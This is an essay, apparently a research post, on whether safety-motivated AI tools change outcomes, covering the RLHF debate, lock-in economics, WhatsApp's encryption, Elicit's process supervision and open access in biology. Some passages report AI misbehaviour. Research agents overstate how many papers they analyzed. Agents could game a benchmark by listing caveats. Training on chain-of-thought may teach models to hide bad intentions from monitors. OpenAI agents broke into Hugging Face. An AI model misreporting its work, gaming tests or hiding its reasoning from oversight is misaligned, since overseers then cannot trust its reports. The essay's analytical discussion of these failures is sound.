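Neither Habryka nor Christiano could cite a forecast from before the event. Habryka remembered defenders of RLHF telling him that the work mattered because it might well not happen otherwise, and he remembered Christiano doubting that it would have such a large commercial effect. Christiano said he had never thought that RLHF wouldn't happen. Habryka said he might be misremembering and suggested going back through their old comments. People who built a tool have reason to say it would have been built anyway when they are accused of doing harm, and to say the opposite when they want credit.

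They disagreed just as much about what the alternative would have looked like. Christiano thought a chatbot trained to imitate good example conversations would have had a very similar effect. He thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was built for conversation and easy to try, at a time when the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. Comparisons he had seen between an OpenAI model trained on examples and one trained with RLHF showed real but modest differences. Habryka thought RLHF made it much easier to control a chatbot in detail, including stopping it from saying controversial things, which he considered the biggest problem with earlier chatbots.

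Soon afterward, Microsoft's rival chatbot in its Bing search engine, known as Sydney, became notorious for hostile replies. The writer Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. On that basis, Habryka treated Sydney as an example of what the next best method would produce, and called it economically unviable. Another commenter thought that Microsoft had simply done a poor job, because Sydney repeated itself in ways that better-trained models without RLHF did not. We can't tell from one hurried product whether the method was at fault or Microsoft used it carelessly. Gwern's more lasting point was that average scores on ordinary tasks may reveal little about how a chatbot behaves when thousands of people are trying to make it misbehave. The modest differences that Christiano cited may therefore reflect the wrong property.

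Christiano says that RLHF made little commercial difference, and also that it was valuable to push people toward a more flexible design. These claims are in some tension, but both can be true if alignment researchers needed the flexibility more than customers did. If Habryka is right that customers needed it too, the same flexibility produced both the shaping effect and the harm from capability side effects.

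### Putting numbers on ChatGPT

Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had an effect equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano objected that if every influence on AI investment received credit at this rate, the total would far exceed the actual changes in investment.

Habryka then explained that he had guessed total AI investment in 2023 was $200–500 billion, that it might vary by about half from year to year, and that about half of this variation depended on which products took off. Products would then account for $50–125 billion of the variation, and $10 billion is 8 to 20 percent of that. With AI investment defined so broadly, Christiano was probably happy to accept the $10 billion as a 2 to 5 percent increase in total investment.

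He also noted a flaw in his own objection. The variances of independent influences add up to the total variance, but their effects partly cancel because some raise investment and others lower it. If investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, a hundred independent influences could each move it by $10 billion, since 100 × 10² = 100². So a long list of large effects doesn't necessarily mean that somebody has counted wrongly.

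Christiano guessed that without the release of ChatGPT, artificial general intelligence would arrive one to four weeks later. Habryka guessed eight to sixteen weeks. Both made these informal guesses in a comment thread, and neither offered a model. Habryka's is higher partly because he thought the money ChatGPT attracted went more directly toward general AI and so did three to five times as much per dollar to hasten it. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made competition between companies much more intense.

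Christiano had estimated that a 2 to 5 percent rise in total investment would speed up AI by one or two weeks. Multiplying that by three to five gives three to ten weeks, so much of their disagreement is about how much the extra investment sped up AI rather than who else would have built RLHF. Both ranges also cover the whole ChatGPT release, not just the part due to RLHF. Habryka attributed at least half of the release's impact to RLHF, and Christiano attributed much less. Christiano's wild guess was that all his own work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He thought the better argument that he had done harm was that safety-minded people had helped to train language models at all.

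His most interesting concession was that most of the follow-up research meant to build on RLHF hadn't worked well with GPT-3 and seemed to start working only with later models. He had expected methods such as debate to become interesting with much smaller models, and was wrong by a factor of about a hundred. He could therefore have waited for other people to do RLHF and spent the time on approaches that suited small models. This seriously weakens the case for the timing effect, because a head start is worth little to people who can't use it yet. It weakens the case for the shaping effect less, because later researchers would still benefit from inheriting RLHF instead of a collection of patches, provided that they would otherwise have inherited the patches.

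The form was open to influence at at least one early point. In 2017 Christiano considered using feedback generated by an algorithm to show that the method could learn from a practical amount of feedback. His manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that going straight to human feedback would be more compelling. How much that conversation mattered depends on whether someone else would have made the same choice a year or two later.

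### A history without early safety concern

David Manheim, who works on AI policy and risk, thinks people who argue about such questions change too little when they imagine the alternative. They remove one technique or company and leave the rest of history in place, including widespread concern about safety. He wrote an imagined history in which nobody took the dangers of general AI seriously, and DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic never existed.

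In Manheim's story, language models arrive late and quietly. Cloud companies sell them as office infrastructure, and the public notices them in 2025 when they start clearing help-desk queues. Companies have little interest in training them on human preferences, because it is expensive and the compliance department can add a list of banned words later. After a series of embarrassing failures, vendors sell "explainability plugins" that generate plausible-sounding explanations of what a model did. Researchers eventually compile a catalog of AI systems gaming their objectives, but companies treat it as a list of bugs to patch. By the time large-scale investment comes, hardware is much better. Progress is explosive, and hardly anyone is prepared for it.

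Without safety motives, most of the tools would still get built, but in worse forms. Customer demand for explanations makes it likely that something called an explanation tool would exist, but not that it would show what the model was really doing, because customers may settle for an explanation that is convincing even if it is wrong. This is a good reply to the common skeptical argument that companies would have paid for interpretability anyway because customers don't want a black box.

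Manheim says his story isn't evidence, and parts of it are too weak to support the outcome he describes. The explosive ending depends on abundant chips, which depend on European antitrust pressure spreading advanced chipmaking technology during the pandemic. The absence of a safety movement doesn't make that particularly likely. Without those abundant chips, the late start might have led to a slower finish as well.

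Manheim defended the general point by noting that solar power languished for a couple of decades without excitement or market pressure, and that companies founded with safety in mind still differ greatly from those that weren't. Christiano, who thinks fundamentals explain more than accidents do, would presumably expect demand to gradually remove such differences. The two views are closer than they look, because Manheim agrees that somebody eventually discovers that larger models work better. He denies that the technology would have come with the same habits and safeguards, and lists of multiple discoveries can't disprove that claim.

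### When safety work removes the pressure for more

Most estimates of what would have been built anyway assume that other people's plans are fixed. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, written after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, argues that safety work changes those plans by changing how much danger people see.

The argument is partly about commercial incentives. An AI company will fund safety work until the next dollar would earn at least as much if spent on capabilities. If a charity supplies safety work that the company wanted, the company can spend less on safety and still end up with about the same amount. The charity then achieves roughly nothing, or does slight harm if the company uses the savings to advance capabilities faster.

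The argument about warning signs goes further, because it applies even to work that companies wouldn't have paid for at the time. Visible failures worry companies and governments, so they put more effort into safety. That effort reduces the failures, and the worry fades. The author compares this to a thermostat. Suppose a free monitoring tool prevents an embarrassing incident in March that would have led a company to build its own monitor by September. The tool's funder can claim credit for only six months of protection. If the incident would also have led to a good law, preventing it might have done harm.

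The author would accept more warning signs for this reason, as long as AI systems aren't yet able to take over. This is risky, and it depends on people responding well to failures. The author admits that responses can come late and can overshoot or fall short. The post's example of Covid-19 isn't encouraging either. The author thinks the world would be better prepared for pandemics now if well-funded lobbyists had been pressing for it beforehand, so a disaster on that scale evidently wasn't enough by itself.

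In 2023, Christiano answered a similar complaint, that RLHF covers up problems people would otherwise fix properly. He thought that companies facing those problems would just adopt RLHF later or find cruder ways to hide them. In his view, the complaint was unreasonably optimistic about how far superficial problems push people toward deep solutions. If he is right, the equilibrium restores the amount of safety effort but not its quality, and a program that improves the quality can still make a lasting difference. The piece that makes the equilibrium argument partly agrees, and says that people who really care about safety will probably do a better job than commercial incentives alone.

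The post exempts alignment moonshots and research on how to verify compliance with an AI treaty, because neither has much effect on how often current systems visibly fail. It is also fairly favorable toward tests that expose misalignment, especially once AI systems could take over if nobody restrained them. The author worries that tests run before then could catch problems while they are still too small to alarm anyone.

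Like additionality, this exemption doesn't automatically extend to a moonshot's by-products. Research toward provably safe advanced AI may not affect today's incidents, but a verification tool that closes security holes in ordinary software could prevent some of them. Companies would also hurry to buy such a tool after a bad break-in. A funder who justifies a moonshot by its useful tools therefore has to answer the equilibrium objection for each tool separately.

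## How a safety motive enters a tool, and why it stays or fades

A safety motive changes a tool only when someone turns it into a decision about the code, license, tests, staff or rules. The change lasts only if later users and owners leave that decision in place. In the formula above, the decision creates Δu, and its survival determines λ.

### Five routes into a tool

Developers with a safety motive can shape a tool most directly by building it before anyone else does. They choose the structure and the default settings, and most later users keep them because changing them takes work. This fails when the developers are so early that nobody needs the tool yet. Around 2021 Ought, a nonprofit that worked on using AI to support human reasoning, built the Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE), which let people inspect the long chains of calls a program makes to a language model. Jungwon Byun,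 who worked on it, said in a 2026 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Radically Better Reasoning*, that it was probably the first tool of its kind and that it came a bit too early. Ought put the code on GitHub, but ICE's defaults could only affect people who adopted it.

A funder can also attach license terms to its money, for example by requiring the recipient to let anyone use and change the code. Such terms affect who can inspect the tool and build on it, but not how well it detects danger. A permissive license lets a company keep its improvements to the code secret, while a copyleft license requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code on the same terms, which may deter companies from using the tool at all.

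License terms also don't determine who will own the product later. In 2023 Ought sold the intellectual property in Elicit, its AI research assistant, to a new company of the same name. Ought (2023) explained that board members with no conflicting interest in the company made the decision, using an independent valuation, and that Ought kept an equity stake. The sale may well have been good for Ought's mission, since it let Elicit raise money. But a funder who wanted the tool to remain under nonprofit ownership would have needed to make that a condition of the grant.

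Developers tune their systems to do well on prominent tests, so programs can influence tools they don't own by supplying the problems a field works on. A recent attempt is Elicit's *BioDecisionBench*, a set of 40 tasks drawn from 26 cases of bad reasoning in drug development. One task asks how to decide whether giving cancer immunotherapy earlier in the day helps patients live longer. One of the 31 points a good answer should make is that patients who live near the hospital tend to get earlier appointments, which could bias the comparison. Elicit's own agent scored 76.6 percent, against 68.7 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 66.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

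Elicit wrote this test, sells the winning product and had not yet published the tasks when it announced the result. The product's lead also depended on a second model that criticized each draft using Elicit's guidance on common reasoning errors, and in preliminary results it had no advantage without that step. Although Elicit says the benchmark measures the research process as well as the answer, the judges in its published example grade the points that appear in the answer. An agent could therefore score well by learning to list the right caveats without checking any of them. If the field notices a test at all, this route usually fails through this kind of gaming.

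Training people works more slowly, and its effects are harder to trace. Several of the researchers behind *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) came through MATS, which pairs newcomers to alignment research with mentors, and the Anthropic Fellows Program. The paper tested ways of steering AI models on tasks too difficult for people to supervise, and found none that worked reliably on three realistic challenges. These researchers can bring to any later job the habit of asking how a method fails when nobody can check the answers. But a new employer's incentives may weaken that habit, and the same skills help make AI more powerful, which adds to H. People who apply to such programs also tend to care about safety already, so it is easy to overstate how much the training changed them.

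Standards and purchasing rules can change a tool even if its builder has no interest in safety. PRISMA 2020 is a set of guidelines for reporting systematic reviews, which gather and weigh all the studies on a question. In May 2026 Elicit announced that its review tool supported PRISMA and that users could reproduce, trace and audit every step. Such rules can fail by rewarding paperwork, as with the plausible but empty explanations in Manheim's imagined history. When they succeed, an alignment program may deserve none of the credit, since medical researchers would have written PRISMA even if nobody had worried about AI.

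### Arthur's model of competing technologies

An early choice can last a long time if a technology becomes more valuable as more people use it. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models this with two technologies that compete for users, and shows that chance events can lock an economy into one of them even if the other is better.

Call the ordinary version of a tool A and the safety-shaped version B. Users arrive one at a time, take whichever version is worth more to them at that moment, and keep it. Suppose one group prefers B by 3 units, leaving aside what anyone else has chosen, and each earlier adopter adds 0.1 to the value of the version they chose. If nA people have adopted A and nB have adopted B, this group will choose A when

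0.1 · nA > 3 + 0.1 · nB

Once A leads by more than 30 adopters (nA − nB > 30), it is the better choice even for people who would otherwise prefer B.

If there is also a second group that prefers A by 3 units, everyone picks their favorite while neither version leads by more than 30, and each newcomer changes the lead by one. Once the lead reaches 31, both groups choose the leader, so every newcomer adds to the lead and the other version never catches up. If each newcomer is equally likely to come from either group, the lead changes like a running score of coin tosses. Each version has a 50 percent chance of winning, and it takes an average of 961 newcomers (31 × 31) for one of them to reach a lead of 31.

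A program that signs up ten users for B before the contest starts raises B's chance of winning from 50 to 66 percent (41/62). This large effect depends heavily on newcomers being evenly split between those who prefer A and those who prefer B. If 55 percent prefer A, B's chance is 0.2 percent without the head start and 1.5 percent with it. B would need a head start of 28 users for a better than even chance.

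The size of the preference matters too. If A's supporters preferred it by only half a unit, a lead of six would be enough to win them over, and a head start of ten would decide the outcome before the first newcomer arrived. Building first therefore works best for properties that users hardly care about, such as the license terms or the tests for harm to third parties discussed earlier, and works badly against a steady commercial preference for something else.

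Arthur also found that lock-in is hard to undo with ordinary taxes and subsidies. In the example, a subsidy of just over 0.1 units per user would bring B's supporters back when A leads by 31. It would take more than 7 units when A leads by 100, and more than 97 when A leads by 1,000. Because the subsidy needed grows with A's lead, a program that aims to change a default should do it early.

Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, pointed out that people in the model can each choose rationally and still produce an inefficient result together. Expectations can strengthen lock-in, because someone who thinks A will win has a reason to choose it now. Arthur's page at the Santa Fe Institute quotes Eric Schmidt, chief technology officer of Sun Microsystems when it launched the programming language Java, as saying that Sun based the launch on Arthur's ideas.

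The result depends on the benefits of adoption continuing to grow. If they stopped growing after the first 25 adopters, popularity could never be worth more than 2.5 units. B's supporters would then keep choosing B however far behind it was, and both versions would survive.

### The dispute over QWERTY

The QWERTY keyboard is the standard example of lock-in. In 1985 the economic historian Paul David argued that typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and that offices bought those machines because typists knew how to use them. Retraining was expensive, so QWERTY survived even though the layout August Dvorak patented in 1936 was arguably faster.

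Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, replied that there was virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. They cited three ergonomic studies in which Dvorak typists were 2.3, 5 and 6.2 percent faster, and concluded that these showed no clear advantage for Dvorak. Gains that small might not justify switching. If a typist loses a month's output learning Dvorak and then types 5 percent faster, they need 20 months to make up the loss. At 2.3 percent they need more than three and a half years.

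Liebowitz and Margolis seem to have the stronger case that QWERTY was not an expensive mistake. But they don't explain why QWERTY in particular survived, and an early lead among trained typists is still the simplest explanation. A program trying to make its design last needs only this part of David's argument, not his claim that the market got stuck with a bad design.

Their rebuttal is still a warning to such programs. If nobody can show that lock-in did much harm even in its most famous example, lock-in may mostly protect choices that make little difference to users. A safety feature that slows users down by 5 percent might survive on inertia, but one that doubles their costs probably won't.

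### When software gets locked in

Most computers now include Dvorak as a free option in the settings, but hardly anyone uses it. People stay with QWERTY because they are trained on it, and making layouts easier to copy doesn't change that.

Copying does affect whether a safety feature stays in a tool. Suppose a company takes an open tool, removes the feature and keeps the file format. Its users can still exchange files with everyone else, so both versions benefit from the same pool of adopters. The 0.1s in Arthur's model then appear on both sides and cancel, and people choose between the versions on preference alone. The feature can therefore disappear even when the tool itself is locked in.

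A feature lasts longer when removing it breaks something that users need. In a messaging network, for example, an app that stops encrypting is useless if the other apps refuse its messages. In an evaluation suite, changing a test can make new scores impossible to compare with old ones. Frequent updates also help, because a company that removes a feature has to remove it again with each update it adopts. By contrast, a script that one person runs on their own data has almost no such protection, and its next user can change whatever they like.

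AI is weakening the lock-in that comes from the effort of rewriting code. Elicit's *What's going on in AI?* (2026), an extract from a letter to investors, lists copying existing software among the tasks at which AI is improving fastest, because the AI can check that its copy gives the same outputs for the same inputs. A default that survived because nobody had time to rewrite it is therefore more likely to be replaced than it was a few years ago. Other people's use of the same protocol, and years of comparable results, are harder to copy.

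### The Signal Protocol in WhatsApp

End-to-end encryption scrambles a message on the sender's phone so that only the recipient's phone can read it, not the company that carries it. Encrypted messaging apps already existed in 2014 (Fortune, 2014), so the safety motive here shaped this kind of tool rather than creating it.

Open Whisper Systems was a small open-source group that wanted to make private communication simple. Over three years, it had developed a free protocol suited to phones, whose owners are often offline when a message arrives. In November 2014, the group's founder, Moxie Marlinspike, announced in *Open Whisper Systems partners with WhatsApp to provide end-to-end encryption* (moxie0, 2014) that WhatsApp was building the protocol into its app. WhatsApp's Android users were already exchanging billions of encrypted messages a day, though the encryption did not yet cover group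 chats or photos.

The work took until April 2016. *WhatsApp's Signal Protocol integration is now complete* (moxie0, 2016) reports that the latest versions of WhatsApp by then encrypted every message and call by default, on phones from iPhones to old Nokias. The service had over a billion monthly users. The EFF, a digital rights group, wrote that mostly hobbyists, whistleblowers and people guarding trade secrets had used such encryption before. Hundreds of millions of people were now using it for the first time.

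Most of them hadn't asked for or chosen it, which is why the default mattered so much. But using the protocol didn't guarantee the same default. A month later, moxie0 (2016) announced in *Open Whisper Systems partners with Google on end-to-end encryption for Allo* that Google would use the same protocol for the private features of its new messaging app, Allo. Users had to open a separate Incognito chat to get end-to-end encryption. The same group supplied the protocol to both companies, so the different defaults must have come from the companies.

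WhatsApp might eventually have encrypted its messages without outside help. Tom's Hardware's *Whatsapp Adopts 'Signal' Protocol For Complete End-To-End Encryption* reports that co-founder Jan Koum considered private communication very important, and suggests that this is probably why the feature went ahead after Facebook bought the company. It is therefore safer to credit Open Whisper Systems with making the encryption come sooner and in a stronger form than with making it happen at all. For example, the group's protocol has forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a key today can't use it to read yesterday's messages. The Open Technology Fund, which supported the group, and WhatsApp itself share the credit for that improvement.

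Adoption also changed the protocol. Users can compare a code to check that nobody is intercepting their messages. A list of English words or a string of letters would have been awkward for WhatsApp's users around the world, so the group added a version with 12 groups of five digits. Projects that refuse such changes on principle tend to stay small.

The integration also made encryption hard for outsiders to remove. Once a WhatsApp app detected that a contact could receive encrypted messages, it would no longer send that contact unencrypted ones, even if the contact went back to an older version. This prevented an attacker from causing two phones to drop encryption. But WhatsApp could still remove it by updating the app on both phones. Whether the company kept encryption depended on what its managers wanted and how angry users would be to lose it.

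### Ought's case for supervising reasoning steps

Open Whisper Systems needed to persuade one company at a time, whereas Ought wanted to influence how the whole AI industry builds its systems, and Elicit was partly a demonstration. Ought's funding came from philanthropists, who had given it about $9 million by July 2022, according to the EA Forum's entry, with the largest share from the Future Fund. Open Philanthropy's *Ought* (2018) records an early grant of $525,000 under "potential risks from advanced AI".

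The argument appears in Ought's *The spectrum* (2022). Developers who supervise outcomes adjust a whole system until its results score well, however it gets them. Developers who supervise process break a task into steps that people understand and judge each step by whether it is the right thing to do. To find out whether iron supplements would help someone, for example, a process-based system would clarify the question, search for papers, discard those with unsuitable patients or weak methods, and combine the rest. An outcome-based system would learn to map questions straight to answers that get high ratings.

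Ought gave two reasons to prefer process. For many important questions, such as the effects of a policy in 30 years, there are no results to train on until it is too late. And a system rewarded for good scores will eventually find unwanted ways to get them, such as tampering with the measurement. If people understand what each part does and why, they have a better chance of avoiding this.

Ought described both process-based and outcome-based training as attractors, meaning that a system built one way tends to stay that way, but thought outcome-based training would attract a much wider range of systems. A developer can nearly always improve a process-based system on any single measure by training all its parts together, and after enough of this the parts no longer mean anything separately. Image recognition and language processing had both gone through this change. The leading labs were also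 better equipped to train on outcomes, and their researchers preferred to. These are increasing returns of the kind Arthur described, and they favored outcome-based systems over Ought's approach.

Ought hoped that the process-based approach could last too. An advanced process-based system might review proposed changes to itself and reject any that made its parts harder to understand. Ought admitted that this would protect only individual systems, and only if there was a fairly clear line between parts that had an understandable role and parts that didn't. More practically, it hoped that if early advanced AI caused trouble, people would switch to process-based systems for the most important uses, provided somebody had already learned how to build them. New laws might also help.

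When Elicit became a company in September 2023, most of Ought's staff went with it, and Ought expected to do very little for the next few years. Elicit already had more than 200,000 users a month and had raised $9 million, about as much as philanthropists had given Ought. In an October post on AI safety, Elicit set out a plan that combined several of the five routes. Its product would teach users to demand transparency, show other companies how to provide it and lead the big labs to support them. Process-based systems would come to dominate with the help of regulation.

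### What became of the aim

They haven't become the main way the leading models learn. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 became much better at mathematics and programming through reinforcement learning, much of it on problems with answers that a computer can check. In January 2025 Elicit published *Against RL*, which argued that reinforcement learning could not deliver safe intelligence in the long run, but also predicted that the method would produce startling results once developers did it properly.

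Andreas Stuhlmüller, who founded Elicit with Byun, told The Cognitive Revolution in 2026 that all the models are now "outcome trained". He had recently asked several research agents to analyze about 100 papers on the toxicity of a type of cancer drug. When he asked how many they had really analyzed, he got the familiar apology that they hadn't done all 100. He blamed the training, which rewards a report that looks complete. This is only an anecdote, but Ought had predicted this kind of failure.

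He thought the labs probably grade final reports in some detail, including whether they look like expert reasoning, but do little to check how the model produced them. He called this speculation, and the labs publish too little about their training for outsiders to be sure.

Researchers still supervise intermediate steps to get better results. Williams and Tureci (2026), in *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome*, report that rewarding the intermediate steps of certain language models improves their reasoning. But these models reason in internal computations, before they produce any words. Ought wanted to supervise steps that a person could follow, and these steps lack that property, which made the method attractive for safety.

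There is now also a safety argument against one form of process supervision. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before answering, and developers read it for signs of bad intentions. Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host, pointed out that if developers punish bad thoughts in training, a model may learn to misbehave without writing them down. Many safety researchers would therefore rather labs didn't train on the chain of thought. Stuhlmüller suggested looking at other evidence, such as which parts of a paper an agent opened. If it never opened the methods section, nobody should trust its opinion of the methods. He would also like models to support their answers with evidence that lets people check the reasoning afterward, as a mathematical proof does. He thinks this approach is underdeveloped outside mathematics.

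Elicit now applies its process supervision at the level of the whole workflow. It uses the labs' outcome-trained models, but its agent first writes a plan in a small programming language that Elicit designed, and ordinary software then carries out the plan. If the plan is to screen 10,000 papers, the software applies the same procedure to every paper. A talk at an Anthropic developer event in 2026 described a research assistant with this design and presented its architecture as an expression of company values. The design guarantees that each step runs but not that the model reads each paper well, so the old problem remains within each step.

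Elicit's stated goal has changed too. In 2022, Ought offered process supervision as an alternative to optimizing for results. In its April 2026 letter to investors, Elicit described its business as turning tasks that are hard to check into tasks that are easy to check, and listed process supervision as one of seven techniques for doing so. Elicit now uses it to break work into pieces that suit models trained on results, which is a sensible adaptation but does not replace that kind of training.

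The motive seems intact. The same letter warns of existential risk from misaligned AI and says that society isn't on track to deal with it. It also explains why Elicit sells mainly to drug companies. Elicit can't start with problems that bring in no revenue, and health economists at large drug companies have to justify their claims to regulators, who expect transparency and good records. About 30 percent of the 20 largest drug companies had signed agreements with Elicit. The letter concedes that much of this work is about persuading authorities that a drug is worth paying for, and that the work isn't central to managing the arrival of advanced AI.

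In 2024 Elicit argued for "alignment windfalls", where a safer system is also immediately worth more to its customers. Elicit's own transparency is a good example, which helps explain why that transparency has lasted. When Elicit launched its current agent in August 2026, it advertised process verification, a citation for every claim and "transparency by default", and did not mention AI risk. Customers who have to satisfy a regulator will keep paying for these features whatever Elicit's founders believe. They would also have paid a competitor for them, which makes it harder to credit Ought's safety motive with more than a head start and a few design details.

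## What openness was worth in biology when the work would have been done anyway

We can't observe what would have happened to Elicit or RLHF under different terms of access. Comparing open AI tools with closed ones doesn't help much either, because they usually differ in other ways. If the open tool has more users, that may be because it is better.

Biology offers stronger evidence. In two cases around 2000, similar research tools were available to biologists on different terms, and the restrictions on some of them later ended. Biologists publish which gene or mouse they worked on, so economists could measure how much research followed in each case.

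### The race for the human genome

The Human Genome Project, a public effort to read the full sequence of human DNA, began in 1990 and planned to finish by 2005. In May 1998 the scientist Craig Venter and his new company, Celera, set out to do the same job within three years. The public project then brought its finishing date forward to 2003 and promised an earlier rough draft. The two sides published drafts together in February 2001. Celera stopped there, while the public project carried on and announced in April 2003 that it had finished.

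The sequence was therefore coming either way, but the public project and Celera offered different access to it. Under the Bermuda rules, laboratories in the public project had to post their data on an open website within 24 hours. Anyone could view Celera's data or order it on a free DVD, but they first had to agree not to redistribute it or use it commercially. Academics could use it free for noncommercial research. Drug companies reportedly paid $5–15 million a year for access, and universities paid $7,500–15,000 per laboratory. Anyone who wanted to sell a product based on Celera's data had to negotiate a license.

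These restrictions lasted two years at most, because a gene became free to use as soon as the public project sequenced it too. Celera's customers knew the genes would be free by 2003. Venter said they paid because they "didn't want to wait for it".

### What two years of restrictions cost

In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, a 2010 working paper published in a journal in 2013, the economist Heidi Williams measured how the restrictions affected later research. She compared 1,682 genes that only Celera had sequenced, about 6 percent of the genes now known, with 2,851 that the public project sequenced in 2001, the year of Celera's draft. For each gene, she counted the papers linking it to a disease or other trait, and checked whether scientists had established such a link and whether any laboratory offered a diagnostic test based on the gene.

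By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on each Celera gene and 2.1 on each of the others. Diagnostic tests used 3 percent of Celera's genes and 5.4 percent of the others.

This simple comparison exaggerates the harm. Part of the public project had targeted genes of known medical importance, such as the one linked to Huntington's disease, so Celera's genes were less promising to begin with. When Williams adjusted for the number of papers on each gene before 2001, the gaps shrank to what she summarizes as 20 to 30 percent. Her individual estimates vary more widely, from about 12 percent for papers to 35 percent for tentative links between a gene and a trait, measured as a share of the average for all genes.

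Her other two tests deal with the problem more directly. In one, she followed each gene over time. Research on a Celera gene increased in the first year after the restrictions ended, and the rate of publication then stayed at the higher level. If researchers had been holding back finished papers until the data became free, publication would have jumped and then dropped, but she found no clear sign of a drop.

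In the other, she compared Celera's genes with each other. The public project sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the remaining 635 in 2003, and the amount of earlier research on a gene did not predict the year. Scientists were soon publishing at similar rates on both groups, but through 2009, when the data end, they still knew less about the genes that had stayed restricted for the extra year. The yearly differences are of borderline significance, and only two pass the usual 5 percent test. Still, the results are consistent with science losing a year of research to a year of restriction and never making it up. The value formula would leave out most of that loss if it counted only the benefits that arrive while the terms of access differ.

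Celera's terms had a large effect even though they were mild. One scientist told Williams she wasn't sure whether the ban on redistribution allowed her to share the data with her own graduate students. To get a license for a new diagnostic test, a company had to describe its idea to Celera, which was developing its own gene-based products. If the company waited until the test worked, it would already have spent its research money and would be in a weak position to bargain.

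Some of the missing research may have moved to other genes, as Williams acknowledges. For that research, the loss would be only the difference in value between the projects people dropped and the ones they took up instead.

### Speed against openness

Williams doesn't claim that Celera did harm overall. Many observers thought the public project sped up because of Celera, which might never have competed without the prospect of charging for data.

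As a rough estimate, suppose each year of restriction prevented a full year of research on the restricted gene. Celera restricted 1,047 genes for up to one year and 635 for up to two, so the loss was at most about 2,300 years of research on a single gene. That averages one month for each of the 27,882 known genes. If Celera's arrival brought forward the sequencing of the average gene by more than a month, it probably did more good than its terms did harm.

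The sum is so small only because the public project existed, so it doesn't show that speed mattered more than openness. The project kept most genes out of Celera's control and limited that control to two years for the rest. Without it, Celera could have applied its terms to far more genes for far longer. The public project is the closer parallel to a safety-motivated program that releases an open tool in a field where companies are building closed ones. Williams's estimate covers only the small part of the genome that the project sequenced after Celera.

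Williams suggests that a government or another buyer could have paid Celera a lump sum to put its genes in the public domain, which might have achieved both speed and openness. A safety funder could make the same offer to an AI company with a useful closed tool. The funder would need to be fairly sure the company wasn't about to release the tool anyway.

### Opening up engineered mice

The other case concerns mice that biologists genetically alter to study disease. The knock-out technique deletes a gene. The Onco technique inserts genes that make a mouse prone to cancer or other diseases, and Cre-lox switches a gene off in a chosen tissue.

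Patents covered all three. But the University of Utah never enforced its patent on knock-out mice, and a nonprofit, the Jackson Laboratory, supplied them roughly at cost. DuPont, which controlled the other two patents, required a license and annual reports on the research. It also claimed a share of the revenue from any resulting commercial product.

In 1998 and 1999 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) persuaded DuPont to relax these terms for academics. Researchers then had only to fill in a one-page form and pay a small fee, according to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016). The Cre-lox deal still protected DuPont's ability to earn money from commercial uses, as Russo reported in *Technology Transfer Pact Could Be A Model for Future Agreements*.

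Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016), in *Of Mice and Academics*, used these agreements as a natural experiment. Biologists who create a new kind of mouse publish a paper describing it, and later users normally cite that paper. The study covered 2,171 mice from papers published between 1987 and 1998. It compared the change in citations for Cre-lox and Onco mice with the change for mice whose terms stayed the same. To take invented numbers, if yearly citations rose from 10 to 15 for the newly opened mice and from 10 to 12 for the others, the study would attribute 3 of the 5 extra citations to the agreements. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influenced all the mice alike, such as growing interest in genetics.

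Citations to the newly opened mice rose by 20 to 40 percent relative to the others, according to Williams, who cites an early version of the study. That is close to her own estimate for genes.

Most of the extra citations came from scientists who hadn't used that mouse before, often at institutions that were new to it too. They also took the work in new directions. As a paper ages, the studies citing it usually cover more familiar ground, and fewer of them introduce new keywords. That decline continued for knock-out mice, but for Cre-lox and Onco mice, the number of new keywords rose again after the agreements.

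A high cost of access most deters people who want to try something unlikely to work. Suppose a success would be worth 100 units and access costs 6. A laboratory with a proven method and a 50 percent chance of success expects to gain 50, so it pays. A newcomer with a strange idea and a 5 percent chance expects to gain only 5, so it does not. If the cost fell to 1, the newcomer would pay too.

The two agreements also increased different kinds of research. The Onco agreement mainly increased applied research. It mostly removed the legal risk of using Onco mice, because the Jackson Laboratory had already been supplying them in defiance of DuPont. The Cre-lox agreement mainly increased basic research, and Cre-lox mice had been much harder to get before it. Permission to use a tool and a supply of it are separate parts of openness.

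Murray and colleagues also found no drop in the creation of new engineered mice, which is reassuring for anyone who worries that openness removes the incentive to build things. But academics who make mice want publications as well as money, so a company deciding whether to spend $50 million on a tool might respond differently.

The study has some weaknesses. Only 130 of the mice were in the two groups that the agreements opened up. Citations show that people used a mouse but not that the research was good. DuPont and the NIH also chose when to sign the agreements, and they might have signed just as demand was about to rise. The data show little sign of this, since citations to the two groups were following similar trends beforehand.

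### Why gene patents seem to have done little harm

Heidi Williams, who found that Celera's restrictions did substantial harm, did not find the same effect for gene patents. Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, matched the exact gene sequences in US patent applications to later scientific research and commercial investment. They found that gene patents had, on average, no important effect on either.

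Patented genes had looked more valuable than other genes even before they were patented. A simple comparison could therefore hide harm, because an important gene might still attract a lot of research even if a patent had reduced it. (Celera's genes were less promising than others, so a simple comparison there would tend to overstate the harm.) Sampat and Williams therefore used records of both successful and failed patent applications, and two methods designed to separate the effect of a patent from the value of the gene.

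The most likely reason the results differ is that a patent and a contract restrict different things. An inventor who wants a patent has to publish the invention. Other scientists can then read about it, and many will ignore the patent unless somebody threatens to sue. But scientists had to accept the terms of Celera's contract before they could see the data.

The evidence from mice supports this explanation. Utah's patent on knock-out mice did little to discourage research, because the university didn't enforce it and the Jackson Laboratory would send the mice to anyone. DuPont's patents mattered because of the conditions attached to them. Williams also cites surveys suggesting that biomedical researchers change their projects when they can't get materials, data or software.

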